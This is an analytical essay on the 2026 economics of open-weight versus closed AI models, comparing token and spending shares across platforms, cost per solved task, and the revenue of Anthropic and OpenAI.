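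In late 2026, though, hosts were not competing hard on price. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) explains that the start-ups that run open models can't get enough chips because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much of the capacity. Hosts with no spare capacity have little reason to undercut each other, so Lambert considers open models "far from a commodity". DeepSeek raised its output prices in August by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla lists as the first such increase for an open model.

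Licences limit the competition too. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that anyone may resell DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2, but a hosting business with revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot for Kimi K3. Moonshot could use that agreement to ask for a share of the income. The chip shortage will probably end, so it only postpones the price war that the commodity argument predicts.

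### The reply: new kinds of work

SemiAnalysis's reasons for a milder outlook are behind its paywall, but Lambert published his own reply on Interconnects in June 2026. He argues that people who depend on a coding agent get more done with a better one, so they will pay well above the running cost for the best. He would pay $2,000 a month for the tools of mid-2026. He also argues that by the time open models are good enough for one kind of work, the leading laboratories can have made another kind possible that only their newest models do well.

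Lambert also expects closed laboratories to stay ahead in efficiency, because they design the model, the harness and the serving system together, while an open developer has to build for many hosts. If greater intelligence stopped being useful, the closed laboratories could compete on speed instead. Lambert builds open models and campaigns for more of them, so he has no obvious reason to favour closed laboratories. He expects the open-model economy to become larger than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but with the money spread thinly over many companies.

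This reply holds only if there is a steady supply of new work. Lambert conceded in April that if programming agents stop getting noticeably better, much of the labs' revenue could come to depend on customer relationships, inertia and better products.

Spending data from the corporate card company Ramp are mixed on whether companies are finding new work for AI. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, while customer service's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian thinks this new work suits cheap, fast models better than the most expensive ones, but the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending, up slightly from a month earlier.

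### Many tokens, few dollars

Open models look strongest on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, put their share at 69.1% of the tokens that went to named models in a week around the start of June. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August were open. But OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models and switch between them. A company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and not appear in these figures.

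The open share also rose on other platforms, from a lower base. Databricks, which sells tools for running and adapting models, reported that open models' share of its business customers' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). At Vercel, whose gateway passes requests on to many models, the open share of tokens rose from 13% in April to 56% in August, but open models received only 14% of the spending, while Anthropic received 64% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

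Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey of 400 American business decision-makers, found a similar split, with open models accounting for 19% of use and 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has an interest in both sides of this comparison.

| Where measured | Month in 2026 | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | June | 69% | – |
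| Vercel's gateway | August | 56% | 14% |
| Menlo Ventures' estimate for businesses | September | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks | November | 31% | – |

The token shares differ so much because each platform has different customers. The gap between open models' share of tokens and their share of spending is more consistent. Judging by the shares on Vercel's gateway, a token from a closed model costs nearly eight times as much as one from an open model. The ratio in Menlo's data is a little over five. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo survey by 观察者网, gives average prices of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. It also says that 89% of American businesses' spending on open models went to Chinese ones.

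The same report helps explain why growth in the use of open models brought in so little money. Over the year to September, their use grew 22.5-fold, compared with 12.1-fold for closed models. But the average price of open models fell to less than a third, so spending on them grew only about sevenfold. Businesses' total spending on AI grew more than fivefold, which left open models' share of that spending about the same.

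Cheap closed models also receive a low share of spending, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that customers distrust open models. Kitson reports that in the first half of September, OpenAI's two strongest models accounted for 27% of the OpenAI tokens on Vercel's gateway and 71% of the money. OpenAI's small Luna and Nano models handled more than twice as many tokens for about a ninth of the spending. Customers of both kinds of developer seem to send bulk work to cheap models and difficult work to expensive ones, most of which are closed.

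### How large is the open-model economy?

Cloutier and colleagues cite Fireworks as an example of open models' success. The company runs these models for other businesses and helps adapt them to each business's data. It processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues say is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026.

The comparison overstates Fireworks' volume relative to OpenAI's because the two figures come from different months. If OpenAI's API grew at the average rate that Menlo reports for closed models, its volume doubled between the end of March and mid-July, by which time Fireworks had already disclosed its 40 trillion. The two volumes would then have been about level. OpenAI's API figure also excludes ChatGPT.

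Fireworks had reason to publicise a large number. It raised $1.5 billion that month, according to Dina's *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence* (2026), and was seeking more by October. Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) puts the company's July revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Spread over 40 trillion tokens a day, that is about 7 cents per million tokens.

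In November Fireworks again reported more than 40 trillion tokens a day, this time counting only models that customers had adapted. It said this part of the business had more than doubled since the summer. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, therefore expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion. But Fireworks had said in July that adapted models already made up over 95% of its 40 trillion. If that was right, doubling would have brought them to at least 76 trillion by November, which makes "more than 40" an oddly low figure to announce.

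Lambert's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Menlo's, which puts all use of open models at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, or 97 trillion a day. That is less than Lambert expects from Fireworks alone. The two estimates may cover different groups of customers. Lambert calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" and says the large cloud companies, which probably host much of the open-model use, don't report it separately. Every source shows rapid growth, but the size of the market is uncertain by a factor of at least two.

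At Menlo's average price, 2,900 trillion tokens a month would cost about $4.5 billion a year. Anthropic alone takes in that much revenue in less than a month.

### Why price per token misleads

Customers want finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they need for it and how often they succeed. Someone usually has to check the result as well. If a failed attempt has to be repeated until one succeeds,

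cost per solved task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking an attempt) / success rate.

In this made-up example, the open model's tokens cost a fifth as much.

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 million | 2 million |
| Success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Cost per solved task, without checking | $5.56 | $3.33 |
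| Cost per solved task, with $10 of checking per attempt | $16.67 | $20.00 |

The open model saves money if a program can check the work for free. If an employee has to spend ten dollars' worth of time on every attempt, the closed model is cheaper. Programmers and lawyers, whose time costs far more than the tokens, can therefore reasonably pay a large premium per token.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured the actual cost of running two pairs of models on its cybersecurity tests, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

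AISI also priced a long simulated attack that used 100 million tokens: about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 cost 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.2 for the same number of tokens, but 2.5 times as much for the same solved tasks. Opus 4.5 cost 71 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro for the same tokens and 45 times as much for the same tasks. If the mix of input and output was similar in both tests, GLM-5.2 needed about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 to solve a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needed about 60% more than Opus 4.5.

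The savings remain large after DeepSeek's price rise in August. Even if the rise had multiplied the whole cost of a task by 4.6, the task would cost $1.29, about a tenth of its cost with Opus 4.5. But AISI's comparison leaves out every task that only the closed model could solve reliably, and customers would be most willing to pay extra for those. It also uses the developers' list prices, although AISI didn't run the open models through their developers.

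The discount is smaller for the strongest open models. In September, a Mozilla report put Kimi K3's list price at 30% of Claude Fable 5's and 60% of the leading closed model's. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### Why SemiAnalysis still used Fable

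SemiAnalysis's staff, like many customers, kept using Fable 5 even though Kimi K3 was cheaper and scored higher. Cloutier and colleagues attribute part of this preference to Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code and Claude Tag. A good harness, the software around a model, finds the right files, keeps a record of what has been tried and lets the user step in.

They give more weight to the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lambert describes a similar experience with open models. He says they handle long material less well than Claude or Codex and need their agent sessions restarted more often. In one test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%, according to Mozilla.

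Such weaknesses matter more in some jobs than in others. People who use a model as an assistant keep giving it new problems, and unpredictable failures soon become tiresome. A company that sorts a million invoices can test an open model on that one task, train it further to correct its mistakes and leave it running. On Interconnects, Lambert predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation and that closed ones will dominate as direct assistants. This would also produce the pattern in the usage data, since automation uses huge numbers of tokens at a low price per token.

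Google's Gemini 3 shows that high scores don't guarantee use even for a closed model. It did extremely well on benchmarks, but Lambert saw "remarkable irrelevance" in agents, where companies were trying out AI tools. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of businesses' API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. Gemini isn't Chinese and customers don't have to host it, so neither concern can explain the fall. An open model with good scores may likewise win little business for reasons other than its openness.

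The product can't explain all of Anthropic's success, though. Customers of Vercel's gateway buy access to models, mostly for use in their own software, yet Anthropic has received at least 61% of their spending every month since December 2025. Companies can also build a good harness around an open model. The programming company Cursor based its own model on a Chinese open one and trained it with help from Fireworks, according to 观察者网. If more companies do this, the advantage of a good product will no longer belong mainly to the closed laboratories.

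### Habit, contracts and security rules

The researchers Nagle and Yue compared use on OpenRouter with benchmark scores and found many people paying for closed models when a better-scoring open one was available. MIT Sloan reports that by switching, those users could have cut their costs by more than 70% and raised benchmark performance by more than 14%. Nagle and Yue also found that open models usually closed the gap within 13 weeks of a closed model's release, down from 27 weeks a year earlier, an even faster decline than SemiAnalysis found.

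Users may have passed up the savings out of habit, or because they had noticed faults that didn't show up in the benchmarks. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but switching models is so easy on OpenRouter that habit should matter less there than almost anywhere else.

Elsewhere, changing supplier takes more effort. A company may have to sign a new contract, have its lawyers approve the new host and test its software again. In a survey for Mozilla, developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones. The most common complaints were the cost of computing (27%) and worries about security, privacy or legal compliance (26%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Closed suppliers usually provide the certificates that hospitals and large companies require.

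Model choices on Vercel's gateway suggest that customers care about price but prefer to stay with the same supplier. Between July and August, nine in ten teams that used Fable 5 cut back, and Fable's share of spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%. The largest group moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a third of the spending on OpenAI models within two days. That quick move to a more expensive model fits the prediction in Lambert's reply.

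Inertia can help open models as well. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, expects a business that has adapted an open model to a task to keep it for years, because setting up another is expensive. Prices can also mislead in the other direction, since investors' money lets many AI companies sell tokens below cost. Some of today's use of both open and closed models may disappear when customers have to pay the full price.

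### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion for January to March 2026 and $11.6 billion for the next three months, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). In the third quarter, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were gaining users, it reached $16.95 billion, about twelve times as much as a year before. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) says most of that revenue came from customers who pay by the token, the part of the business most exposed to cheaper rivals.

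Growth did slow, from $6.9 billion added in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, points out that this was the first quarter to add fewer dollars than the one before. Collins also warns that comparisons with other firms are unreliable because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue, including the cloud company's cut.

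Anthropic also swung from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes this to $5 billion of computing power rented on a short-term basis. A company losing customers to open models would hardly need so much extra capacity at short notice. The slower growth is harder to interpret because it could reflect a shortage of chips, customers moving to cheaper Claude models, or competition from open models, and the accounts don't separate these causes.

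Less is public about OpenAI. In February 2026 investors valued it at $840 billion. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* calculates that this was 42 times its revenue over the previous year, which puts that revenue at about $20 billion. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of businesses' API spending grew from 27% to 31% over the year to September. Since the whole market multiplied in size, OpenAI's sales to businesses must have grown several-fold.

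Shorter catch-up times and fast-growing revenue are compatible. As a rough guide,

income from an advance = monthly revenue × months before an open model matches it.

By SemiAnalysis's measure, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with closed ones in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agentic era. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Multiplying the two changes suggests that an advance brought in nearly seven times as much as before, although it stayed exclusive for little more than half as long. This estimate ignores costs and any sales after open models catch up, but the increase is so large that even fairly big errors wouldn't erase it.

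If the time open models take to catch up keeps halving every 17.5 months, a laboratory's revenue has to grow by about 4% a month for each advance to earn as much as the last. Anthropic's revenue grew by the equivalent of more than 13% a month between the second and third quarters. But Kharazian reports that in October Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by only 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI, while the average price of a token fell by 21%. One month of data from one card company is weak evidence. Still, about 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two laboratories' revenue in Ramp's data, so growth could slow quickly if fairly few customers decided to spend less.
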